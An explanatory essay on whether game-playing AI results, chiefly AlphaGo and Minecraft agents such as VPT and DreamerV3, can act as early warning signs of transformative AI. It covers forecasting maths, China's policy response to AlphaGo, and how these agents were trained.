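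Warning signs are likely to become harder for the public to see. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, many of them from leading AI companies, about AI that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such systems, half expected them to stay internal and only a fifth expected a public release. Progress in games is easier to see, because anyone can watch a recording of an agent playing. But when asked what milestones to look for, the researchers most often mentioned coding ability, and games were not among their main answers.

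The same interviews show why it is hard to agree on an action. Participants were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One objected that a line set too early would hold back useful work and a line set too late would be useless. Another said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. The tests therefore conflict, because making a milestone precise enough to be hard to dispute tends to make it a worse sign of transformative AI. This problem is severe for a Minecraft score, which is about as concrete as a milestone can be.

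People can at least write down in advance what action to take, though someone with authority still has to adopt the proposal. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets out safeguards for AI that automates AI development, along with thresholds for its abilities. One threshold is met if AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. For the automation of AI development more generally, the paper suggests tracking how much code AI agents write on their own and whether they can do tasks that take human researchers weeks.

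### How much a milestone should change our minds

The second test is the one that impressive demonstrations most often fail, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI is near, so that it is near in 20 of 100 possible worlds.

Take a weak milestone first, such as a new record in Minecraft. Say it has a probability of 0.9 if transformative AI is near and 0.6 if it isn't, because developers would probably get there anyway. It then happens in 18 of the 20 worlds where transformative AI is near and in 48 of the other 80. Of the 66 worlds where people see the record, transformative AI is near in 18, or about 27%. In symbols, with $N$ for "near" and $M$ for the milestone,

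$$P(N \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(M \mid N)\,P(N) + P(M \mid \text{not } N)\,P(\text{not } N)} = \frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.48} \approx 0.27.$$

A stronger milestone might be a model that learned mainly from games and then did paid office work it had never practised. Say this also has a probability of 0.9 if transformative AI is near, but only 0.1 if it isn't. It then happens in 18 of the 20 worlds where transformative AI is near and 8 of the 80 where it isn't, so seeing it raises the chance that transformative AI is near to 18 in 26, or about 69%. With these numbers, it is stronger evidence than the first milestone only because it is less likely to happen when transformative AI isn't near.

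The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, which gives 1.5 for the weak milestone and 9 for the strong one. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CruxBench* that likelihood ratios ignore how probable the signal is. An event with probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 also has a ratio of 9, but it will almost certainly never happen, so there is little point in waiting for it.

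They instead use the value of information, which is the amount by which we should expect our uncertainty to fall once we know whether the milestone happened:

$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0).$$

Here $p$ is the starting chance, $q$ is the probability that the milestone happens, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the updated chances if it does and doesn't happen, respectively. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 (certain) to 1 (fifty-fifty).

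| Invented milestone | Probability if near | Probability if not near | Chance if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% | 0.05 bits |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% | 0.36 bits |
| Freak event | 0.009 | 0.001 | 69% | 20% | 0.002 bits |

Finding questions with a high value of information is difficult. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose informative questions about 293 events on a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved when each question was answered. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Careful interviews with people may work better. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues had experts build small networks of linked forecasting questions about the risk from AI. Eight forecasters with excellent track records judged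 the resulting questions about 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The panel was small and its scores rest on the forecasters' own guesses about a distant outcome, but the result gives some support to the kind of structured interviewing that Cremer and Whittlestone recommended.

### When the alarm stays silent

Failing to reach the weak milestone lowers the chance that transformative AI is near by 14 percentage points, while reaching it raises the chance by only 7. The milestone isn't reached in 34 of the 100 worlds, and transformative AI is near in only 2 of those, or about 6%. Someone using this milestone as their alarm would therefore feel much safer if it weren't reached.

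If the milestone had a 0.9 probability of being reached when transformative AI is near, not reaching it would justify lowering the chance that transformative AI is near from 20% to 6%. But transformative AI might come from language models while few developers bother with Minecraft. The milestone might then have a probability of 0.6 whether or not transformative AI is near, so not reaching it would be no evidence either way and the chance would still be 20%. A government that believed the chance was 6% might put off work it would have started at 20%.

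People are reassured when warning signs don't appear. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview published about seven months after his article, Etzioni said that if the canaries don't fall, the danger is "still just hypothetical. Decades, maybe even centuries out." ChatGPT arrived about two years later. That doesn't prove him wrong about superintelligence, but it does show that the lack of fallen canaries was a poor guide to the next few years. People worried about AI reason similarly. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, the worried group expected to become less concerned if AI progressed for years without developing a particular set of dangerous abilities.

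It is reasonable to be reassured when AI models lack abilities that a dangerous system would almost certainly need. But a dangerous system might not need to play Minecraft well, so a gameplay-video model that keeps failing at the game should reassure us very little.

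## AlphaGo and the Chinese government's response

No government appears to have changed its policy because of a Minecraft agent, so AlphaGo is the best test of whether a game result can change government policy. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat two of the world's strongest Go players in 2016 and 2017, and people often credit it with prompting China's national AI plan. It read board positions rather than video, but like many Minecraft agents, it learned first by copying people and then by trial and error.

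### How AlphaGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible sequences of play. The same calculation for chess gives about $10^{123}$. No computer can search either game in full, so a program has to pick out a few promising moves and judge where they lead without playing every line to the end.

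Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo to do this in three stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it hadn't seen, while the best earlier program managed 44%. This is behaviour cloning, and it needed no inverse dynamics model because Go records list every move.
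2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It ended up beating the original in more than 80% of games.
3. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions that each came from a different game of self-play. When the researchers tried training it on the human games instead, it largely memorised the results.

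During a match, AlphaGo also searched ahead. It simulated many continuations, and at each step of a simulation it chose the move $a$ in position $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, $P$ is the first network's estimate of the probability that an expert would play it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that a good human player would consider and shifts towards the ones that turn out well. The imitation network gave better values of $P$ than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

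In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Experts had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. An improved version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017.

AlphaGo could also do more than imitate. Commentators took its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, as DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed all earlier versions without training on any human games.

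### Why AlphaGo was better evidence than Deep Blue

In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Invented numbers can illustrate his point that the first feats AI achieves tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose researchers rate the difficulty of ten tasks for a machine at 100 each, when the true difficulties run from 55 to 145 and average 100. As AI improves, it will manage the task at 55 first, and anyone who trusts the ratings will conclude that AI has reached 100. That success is evidence of progress, since AI was below 55 before, but of much less progress than people think.

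Yudkowsky thought chess was a task of this kind. Some people had expected that beating the world champion would require a step towards general intelligence. Deep Blue instead searched a huge number of positions and scored them with a formula its developers had designed by hand for chess. In his view, people mostly learned in 1997 that a machine could play superb chess using techniques that were hard to apply to anything else.

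AlphaGo's methods were much more general than Deep Blue's. Its networks learned to judge positions from recorded games and self-play, and Silver and colleagues estimated that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Yudkowsky therefore took the win mainly as a sign that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected. He also reasoned that if the brain's general learning ability gave people an advantage anywhere, it should have been at Go. Since a trained network won anyway, he concluded that this ability was probably easier to match than he had thought.

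This has held up fairly well. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi with a single algorithm. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AlphaGo's most direct descendant. But in board games and formal proofs a computer can check whether it has succeeded, which it can't do in most jobs. The chatbots that later changed many people's minds about AI came mainly from training models to predict text.

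### Whether AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment"

In his book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, made a popular comparison between AlphaGo and Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 stunned Americans and led to the creation of NASA and the race to the Moon. By Lee's account, the defeats at Go similarly shocked China into a national effort that produced the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017.

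The best evidence for this comes from two professors who advised on the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Quartz and Axios, in *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), reported much the same. However, all three relied on one New York Times article, which didn't name the professors, so they count as a single piece of evidence. Harvard's Belfer Center traces China's AI drive to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat, but it takes this claim from Kai-Fu Lee's book.

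The order of events helps to show how much AlphaGo could have caused:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposes a state-funded "China Brain" project |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Government agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| July 2016 | By this point, central authorities have approved the drafting of a national AI plan |
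| Summer 2016 | The government announces 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
| February or May 2017 (accounts differ) | The government adds AI as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases the national plan |

Ke Jie's defeat could not have started the plan, because officials had approved its drafting at least ten months earlier. They completed the text six weeks after his last game against AlphaGo. This weakens the account in Newsweek (2019), which follows Kai-Fu Lee in presenting Ke's loss as the turning point.

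The match against Lee Sedol fits the dates much better. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese defence innovation, wrote in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) that the match appears to have helped prompt the decision to draft a plan. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan Yunhe, the engineer who led the research on which the plan drew, listed AlphaGo among the breakthroughs that had raised expectations of AI and urged China to plan its own strategy as soon as possible.

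But much of the planning was already under way. Kania points out that the final plan resembles Robin Li's proposal from the year before the match. Pan and other experts who worked on the plan even give its dates as 2015–2030 in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). The three-year plan of May 2016 came only two months after the match, which is probably too soon for several agencies to have written it in response. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, since local governments and companies had their own plans and important parts of the 2017 plan came from earlier national plans.

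The list of megaprojects is also some evidence against the Sputnik story. This list of national scientific priorities came out a few months after Lee Sedol's defeat without AI on it, and China's leaders took at least another half a year to add it. If the defeat had shocked them as Sputnik shocked Americans, we would expect AI to have been on the list from the start.

Officials had other motives. The Obama administration published its own AI strategies in 2016, and Chinese planners were watching the United States closely. In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) found that the plan served the interests of the science ministry, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. Creemers described the plan as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", with a long list of goals and little detail on how to reach them.

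AlphaGo therefore probably made the plan come sooner and gave it higher priority, though China would very likely have had a national AI plan within a few years anyway. Even so, no other game result seems to have influenced a government as much.

### What China did next

In the plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition". According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it aimed for China to match the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020 and a trillion in 2030. The plan also called for closer links between civilian and military research, and for AI to support military command.

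At least 15 government bodies then joined the office that promotes the plan, as did parts of the military. Pan became head of its 27-member advisory committee, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Beijing announced a 13.8 billion yuan (about $2 billion) AI park. Newsweek reported that private entrepreneurs also invested, but the investment boom began before the plan. According to Ding, investment in Chinese AI from 2014 to 2016 already exceeded the total for all earlier years.

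The State Council promised laws and ethical rules for AI, an "early warning mechanism" for AI security, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety by 2025. Creemers and colleagues considered this unusually foresighted. But the State Council was concerned about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the longer term. The passage on early warning sets no threshold at which anyone would have to slow down, and the State Council said safety should be achieved while "vigorously developing" AI.

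Pan's article suggests why the match didn't make people more cautious. He mentioned famous scientists' warnings that AI could end the human race, but wrote that machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within the next 60 years. Someone with that view would see AlphaGo as a reason to build AI faster, because the economic benefits seemed close and the danger seemed decades away.

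### How AlphaGo does on the five tests

AlphaGo does best on visibility. Nobody could dispute the score, and Hassabis puts the audience for the Lee Sedol match at over 200 million. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Ding called the match a "watershed moment" because people all over China could watch it. But a government can limit such publicity. Axios reported that the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat the following year.

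AlphaGo's win partly meets the requirement that a fire alarm be named in advance. Researchers had long treated Go as a grand challenge, and Yudkowsky recalled people giving it as an example of what we would see shortly before AGI. But people had not agreed on a date by which a machine had to win, or on what a win would mean.

It is still hard to say whether a win at Go was much more likely if transformative AI was near. Yudkowsky wrote that it might be a reliable sign of AGI within ten years, but that we would need to watch something like a thousand Earths to find out. Ten years after the match, Hassabis described AGI as "on the horizon". If he is right, the win came at least a decade before AGI, early enough to be a useful warning. But that would be only one case, and Hassabis, as the head of an AI company, has reasons to see his own program as the start of something big.

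AlphaGo clearly fails the last test, because no one with authority had agreed on what to do if a machine won. This failure seems to have mattered most, because it left each government free to decide what the result meant. China's leaders had good reason to see it as a sign that they were behind. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the lesson as being that AI would be critical to economic and military power and that the West was ahead.

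This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's idea of a fire alarm. Common knowledge of a fire helps everyone leave the building because each person is safer outside. But governments that learn AI is powerful may each feel safer if they develop it first. Common knowledge can then make things worse, because every government also knows that its rivals have seen the same result and may be speeding up, so an alarm meant to slow AI down could easily start a race.

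Governments may not always respond this way. In 2016 few officials anywhere thought of advanced AI as a danger to their own country, and a government that already did might respond to a similar result by seeking an agreement with its rivals. But people would have to see the result as a sign of danger, and winning a game shows only that the AI is capable.

Gameplay-video models have the same problem and would probably attract less attention than AlphaGo, which beat a famous champion at a game that people in China have played for thousands of years. Finding a diamond in Minecraft doesn't involve beating anyone, and millions of children can already do it.

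## VPT: learning Minecraft from online video

VPT, which OpenAI released in June 2022, was the first AI agent reported to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. Journalists mostly credited the 70,000 hours of online video it learned from, but the result also depended on paid players, a hand-designed reward and a huge amount of practice. If VPT's success came mostly from the video, it was a sign that AI could learn many other activities in the same way, but if it came mostly from the reward, it was mainly a result about Minecraft.

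### Labelling the video

To get recordings with the key presses logged, OpenAI advertised on the freelancing site Upwork for contractors to play Minecraft at $20 an hour, with no experience necessary. At first, OpenAI told them only to play as they normally would in survival mode, where players start with nothing and must gather or make everything they use. Baker and colleagues trained their inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

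The model received 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play, and estimated the action at every frame. It had few later frames to use for estimates near the end of a clip, so the researchers moved the 128-frame window along each video in steps of 64 frames and kept only the estimates for the middle 64.

Suppose a player reaches a fork in a cave. A model given only past frames has to predict whether the player will go left or right, which the player may not have decided yet. An inverse dynamics model is also given the next few frames, so if the view swings left, it can infer that the player moved the mouse left. This mostly requires knowledge of how the game responds to its controls, which is the same for every player. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data to do equally well.

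On contractor recordings it hadn't trained on, the model got 90.6% of key presses right, and its estimates explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. Scattered errors probably do little harm, because the next model learns from what players usually do. The accuracy of the labels on the online video is harder to determine, because that footage looked somewhat different from the contractors' recordings and came with no record of the keys to check against.

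Much of the 270,000 hours of online video the researchers found was unsuitable because it showed the presenter's face or a channel logo, or came from a different version of the game. They paid five workers a cent per image to sort 8,800 frames, trained a classifier on the results, and used it to pick out the clean stretches. This left about 70,000 hours, or eight years of non-stop play. The inverse dynamics model then inferred the player's actions in this footage.

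The 1,962 hours of contractor recordings cost about $40,000. At the same hourly rate, 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million. The researchers could probably have spent less than $40,000. In a smaller experiment, they trained versions of the inverse dynamics model on different amounts of recordings, used each version to label the same videos, and trained a new player on each set of labels. With fewer than 10 hours of recordings, the player crafted nothing. With 50 hours, it made crafting tables, and beyond 100 hours (about $2,000 worth) it improved little if at all. Even a small company could afford 100 hours of labelled work, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat the method elsewhere, provided that a large amount of video of the work already exists.

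### Copying the players

The second model learned by behaviour cloning to choose actions from past frames alone. Its training objective was

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \dots, o_T).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability it gives to an action, and $p_{\text{IDM}}$ is the inverse dynamics model's estimate of what the player did. The penalty at each frame is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the inferred action. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

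Players press nothing in about 35% of frames, for example while they wait for something or fetch a drink. Early versions of the model, trained to imitate players, often did nothing in more than 95% of frames. The researchers fixed this problem by cutting idle frames out of the training data.

They also had to stop the model from mixing different players' actions. Suppose that in the same situation, half of players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A model that decides on each key separately will press each of the four keys half the time, and will match what either group did only one time in eight. A model that chooses among whole combinations avoids this, but 20 buttons and a mouse allow more than 120 million combinations. The researchers ruled out pointless combinations, such as forward and back together, and had the model choose the mouse movement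 separately, which left fewer than 9,000 button combinations.

The resulting model had half a billion weights, which was small compared with the language models of the time. GPT-3, from 2020, had 350 times as many. Training went through the 70,000 hours of video 30 times.

### What imitation achieved

Baker and colleagues put this model into new Minecraft worlds for an hour at a time, or 72,000 actions, without further training. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, took items from village chests and did "pillar jumps", in which a player rises by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath. The model had not been rewarded for any of these behaviours.

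The model still played very poorly. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. It never went on to make a tool.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on two narrower sets of recordings. The first was about 3,000 hours of online video from the start of a game. They found these videos by searching for words such as "episode 1" and kept the first five minutes of each. After training on this set, the model collected 4.3 times as many logs and made 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but it did nothing new. The second set, which cost about $8,000, was about 420 hours of contractors building a basic house. After training on that set, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make wooden tools and then stone ones.

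So a small amount of footage with a clear purpose and correct action labels helped more than thousands of hours of selected online video did. The contractors had often spent their first two minutes making these tools, so the recordings contained many examples to copy. But a model trained only on the house recordings did much worse than one that was first trained on the online video.

OpenAI also reported that more video led to more skill. Models began to make crafting tables only after training on more than 5,000 hours, and after fine-tuning on the house recordings, only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. This looks like the pattern in language models, where new abilities appeared as developers scaled up the training. But the 70,000-hour model was also seven times as large as the others in the comparison, and larger models did better in a separate test on the house recordings.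 Model size may therefore explain the stone tools as much as the amount of video does.

Before fine-tuning, larger models even seemed to play worse. The smallest of the three that the researchers compared, with 71 million weights, played best and made a few wooden tools. The researchers suspected that the larger models relied too much on the look of online footage. More generally, how well a model predicted players' actions was an unreliable guide to how well it played. That would have made VPT hard to use for forecasting, because forecasters can't extrapolate a training curve to future abilities if those abilities don't improve along with the curve.

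### The diamond pickaxe

In the last stage, the agent practised by reinforcement learning. It had ten minutes, starting with nothing, to make a diamond pickaxe. To save computing, the researchers used a version of the model with about 248 million weights. They worked backwards from the pickaxe to list what a player would need, then gave a reward for each item:

| Item | Reward for collecting the full amount |
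|---|---|
| 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestones, a stone pickaxe, a furnace | 1 for each kind of item |
| 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 for each kind of item |
| 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, an iron pickaxe | 4 for each kind of item |
| 3 diamonds | 8 |
| A diamond pickaxe | 8 |

Partial amounts earned partial rewards, so each log was worth an eighth of a point. Everything up to the iron pickaxe and the torches was worth 24 points in total, and the rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no limit.

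The agent still had a lot to learn on its own. A person with an iron pickaxe often needs more than 10,000 more actions to find a diamond, and the agent got no points for searching in the right place. The rewards could also be misleading. Once the agent had a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn points for cobblestone was to dig straight down, but that left the crafting table on the surface, where the agent could no longer use it to make a stone pickaxe.

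Another difficulty was that practice could erase what the model had learned from video. It had seen players use furnaces, but it would get no benefit from this until it had stone and iron ore. By then, many rounds of training on chopping trees might have removed the habit. The researchers therefore added a penalty,

$$L = \rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of the original video-trained model, $\pi_{\text{pt}}$. The strength of the penalty, $\rho$, started at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending near 0.03. Reinforcement learning agents often get a bonus for acting randomly when they have no idea what to do. VPT acted as a human player might instead.

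The researchers compared four versions:

| Starting point | How far the agent got | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | Some sticks from broken leaves, but no reliable supply of logs | Almost none |
| Online video | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron | About 13 |
| Online video and early-game video, without the penalty | Crafting tables | Low |
| Online video and early-game video, with the penalty | Diamond pickaxes | About 25 |

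The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, in 2.5%. The corresponding figures for contractors with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12% within ten minutes. The agent therefore did at least as well as the contractors up to finding a diamond, but it went on to make the pickaxe in only about one in eight of the episodes in which it found one, while the contractors did so in most of theirs.

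This took about 1.4 million episodes, which comes to more than 25 years of play and is over three times the length of the video. Most of the processors in this stage ran copies of the game. The computing for each stage was:

| Stage | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training the inverse dynamics model | 32 A100 GPUs | 4 days |
| Behaviour cloning on 70,000 hours of video | 720 V100 GPUs | About 9 days |
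| Fine-tuning on early-game video | 16 A100 GPUs | About 2 days |
| Fine-tuning on the house recordings | 16 A100 GPUs | About 6 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs | About 6 days |

### The MineRL contest

VPT looks like a huge advance compared with the 2019 MineRL contest. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reported that none of the 662 submissions found a diamond in the 15 minutes allowed. The best team came within an item or two of a diamond.

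But the organisers had deliberately made the contest hard because they wanted methods that learn from little experience. Each finalist's agent had to learn from scratch within six days on modest hardware, and could practise for only 8 million frames, or about 110 hours of play. VPT practised for about 2,000 times as many frames, after training on a large amount of online video. However, contest agents could craft an item with one command, whereas VPT had to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place with a mouse.

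The 2021 contest offers a better comparison, because it had a separate track with no limits on computing or hand-written instructions. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reported that the track's winning team, WinOrGoHome, found diamonds in 21 of 100 episodes. The team used reinforcement learning without pretraining on video, and its agent practised for 2.5 billion frames, about a seventh of VPT's total.

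WinOrGoHome achieved this by using its knowledge of the game. It replaced the usual controls with 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they would be pointless, and designed more elaborate rewards. Its agent also received a list of what it was carrying, while VPT had to read this off the screen. The runner-up, X3, wrote most of its agent's behaviour by hand and used learning only for chopping trees, because rules for finding a tree and walking up to it are hard to write. X3's agent found a diamond in 10% of its runs.

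Baker and colleagues compared VPT's diamond rate with that of earlier agents that had succeeded about 0.1% of the time. VPT's rate of almost 20% was no improvement on WinOrGoHome's 21%, although VPT had five minutes less and much harder controls. VPT also went one step further by making a diamond pickaxe.

### How much of the result came from video

The contest suggests that video mainly replaced the engineering that WinOrGoHome's team had done by hand. An untrained agent needs help to get past the first log. WinOrGoHome provided that help by simplifying the controls, while VPT learned by copying people.

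This is an advantage outside Minecraft because an expert can design 20 useful actions for one game, but nobody could do that for every program an office worker uses. A model might learn the habits for all of those programs from video of people using them.

The agent relied on the rewards for direction. Without them, the video-trained model wandered about and occasionally made a crafting table, even though it had seen players do much more. Baker and colleagues called the reward function "handcrafted". They didn't report an attempt with a reward for the pickaxe alone, which would have shown whether the agent could complete the many intermediate steps using only what it had learned from human players. They also ran each training experiment only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance, though the gap between VPT and an agent trained from scratch is far too large for that.

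Since each new goal would need its own list of rewards, the researchers also tried giving the model instructions in words. They trained a version of it on about 17,000 hours of video with captions of what players said as they played. When they gave it the sentence "I'm going to chop wood", it collected more logs, and similar sentences worked for seeds and dirt. But they couldn't get it to hunt animals, pick flowers or make any visible progress on a house. If they asked for a wooden pickaxe when it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, since that is what players normally do. The researchers judged this control "too weak to be practically useful".

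That is a serious limitation for an agent meant to do people's work. A useful assistant has to do what its user asks even when most people would do something else, and VPT was trained to do what most people do. Early language models had the same problem, and developers largely fixed it with further training, so it was never a reason to think the method was a dead end.

VPT was good evidence that online video can teach a model to operate a complicated set of controls. It was much weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the steps of the plan as rewards. It provided no direct evidence about transfer, because they tested it only in Minecraft.

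### How people reacted

OpenAI described VPT as "a step towards general computer-using agents" because it used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. In the paper, the researchers went further and suggested that a version trained with text could conceivably combine GPT's ability to follow instructions with the ability to act on a computer. They didn't present this possibility as a warning. They expected the models to cause no direct harm to society, and mentioned only that future versions might copy inappropriate behaviour from the internet. OpenAI publicly released the model's weights and the contractors' recordings.

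The NeurIPS machine learning conference chose the VPT paper for an oral presentation, which UBC Computer Science's *NeurIPS'22* (2022) describes as an honour for only 2% of accepted papers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest AI builds a Diamond Axe in Minecraft* suggested that models could soon operate everyday software in a rudimentary way, for instance to edit images in Photoshop. (It also wrongly reported that OpenAI had paid just under $2,000 for the contractors' 2,000 hours. That was the price of the 100 hours that might have been enough.) According to Popular Science's *Why researchers are teaching AI to play Minecraft*, researchers hoped that the work might one day contribute to self-driving cars and almost unlimited clean energy.

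The gaming press treated the danger as a joke. In PC Gamer's *How do you train an AI to play Minecraft?*, the writer joked that OpenAI would be "first against the wall" after the robot uprising for making an AI sit through eight years of Minecraft. GamesRadar's *This AI learned to play Minecraft after watching 70,000 hours of YouTube* said we were one step closer to *Terminator* coming true, then described the agent chopping down trees. These articles are unlikely to have convinced anyone that it was now acceptable to worry about AI, and if anything, the jokes made sincere worry look a little sillier.

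One commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI has trained a neural network to competently play Minecraft* wrote, after reading OpenAI's post, that the real news was learning from "random internet videos" and not the game itself. On LessWrong, where many people already expected AI to become dangerous, the discussion was short and mostly technical. One commenter admired how many kinds of training OpenAI had combined. Another saw a possible use for VPT in safety research, asking whether it could help to test quantilizers, a proposed type of safer AI that chooses at random among the better actions a person might take instead of always looking for the best one.

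Nobody appears to have changed a forecast or a policy because of VPT. Ajeya Cotra, a prominent AI forecaster, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), published about six weeks after VPT. But the timing is very weak evidence of a connection, since she was revising a forecast from two years earlier and language models had improved greatly in the meantime.

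Governments and companies also had nothing to act on. MineRL's organisers had already set finding a diamond as a goal, but only as a research challenge. Even an official who followed the research closely would therefore have had to decide from scratch whether a diamond pickaxe in one episode out of forty was a reason to act.

VPT is more than four years old, and later agents have progressed further in Minecraft. The computer-using agents OpenAI hoped for have largely arrived, through language models. However, Standard Intelligence still labels its screen recordings in much the same way as VPT did.

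## Dreamer and Pan: later models that learn Minecraft

VPT learned how to play from video and what to aim for from a list of rewards, and it needed more than 25 years of practice to find diamonds and make a pickaxe. Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 later found diamonds without human recordings, and its successor, Dreamer 4, found them without practising in the game. Pan, from the start-up Pantograph, pursues goals for which nobody wrote a reward. These results are encouraging for the general approach, but they make finding a diamond a poor warning sign, because an AI that finds one could have any of several quite different abilities.

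### DreamerV3: diamonds without recordings

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented DreamerV3 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm. They applied it with the same settings to more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. Nature published a later version, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, in 2025.

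The algorithm trains three neural networks together while the agent plays. A world model predicts what each action will lead to, a critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and an actor chooses the actions.

The world model compresses each frame into a short code, $z_t$, and keeps a running memory, $h_t$, of what has happened so far. At each step it computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad \hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

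The network updates its memory with the last action, $a_{t-1}$, then predicts the code for the next frame, $\hat{z}_t$, and the reward, $\hat{r}_t$. Training compares the predicted code with the actual next frame's code. The network also has to rebuild each image from its code, so the code has to preserve most of what was on the screen.

To practise, the agent starts from a moment in its past play, such as standing in front of a tree, and continues without the game. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and the actor uses that prediction to pick its next action. This continues for only about 15 steps, or three-quarters of a second of play. The critic then estimates the reward that would follow, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated.

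The actor tries to maximise

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997,$$

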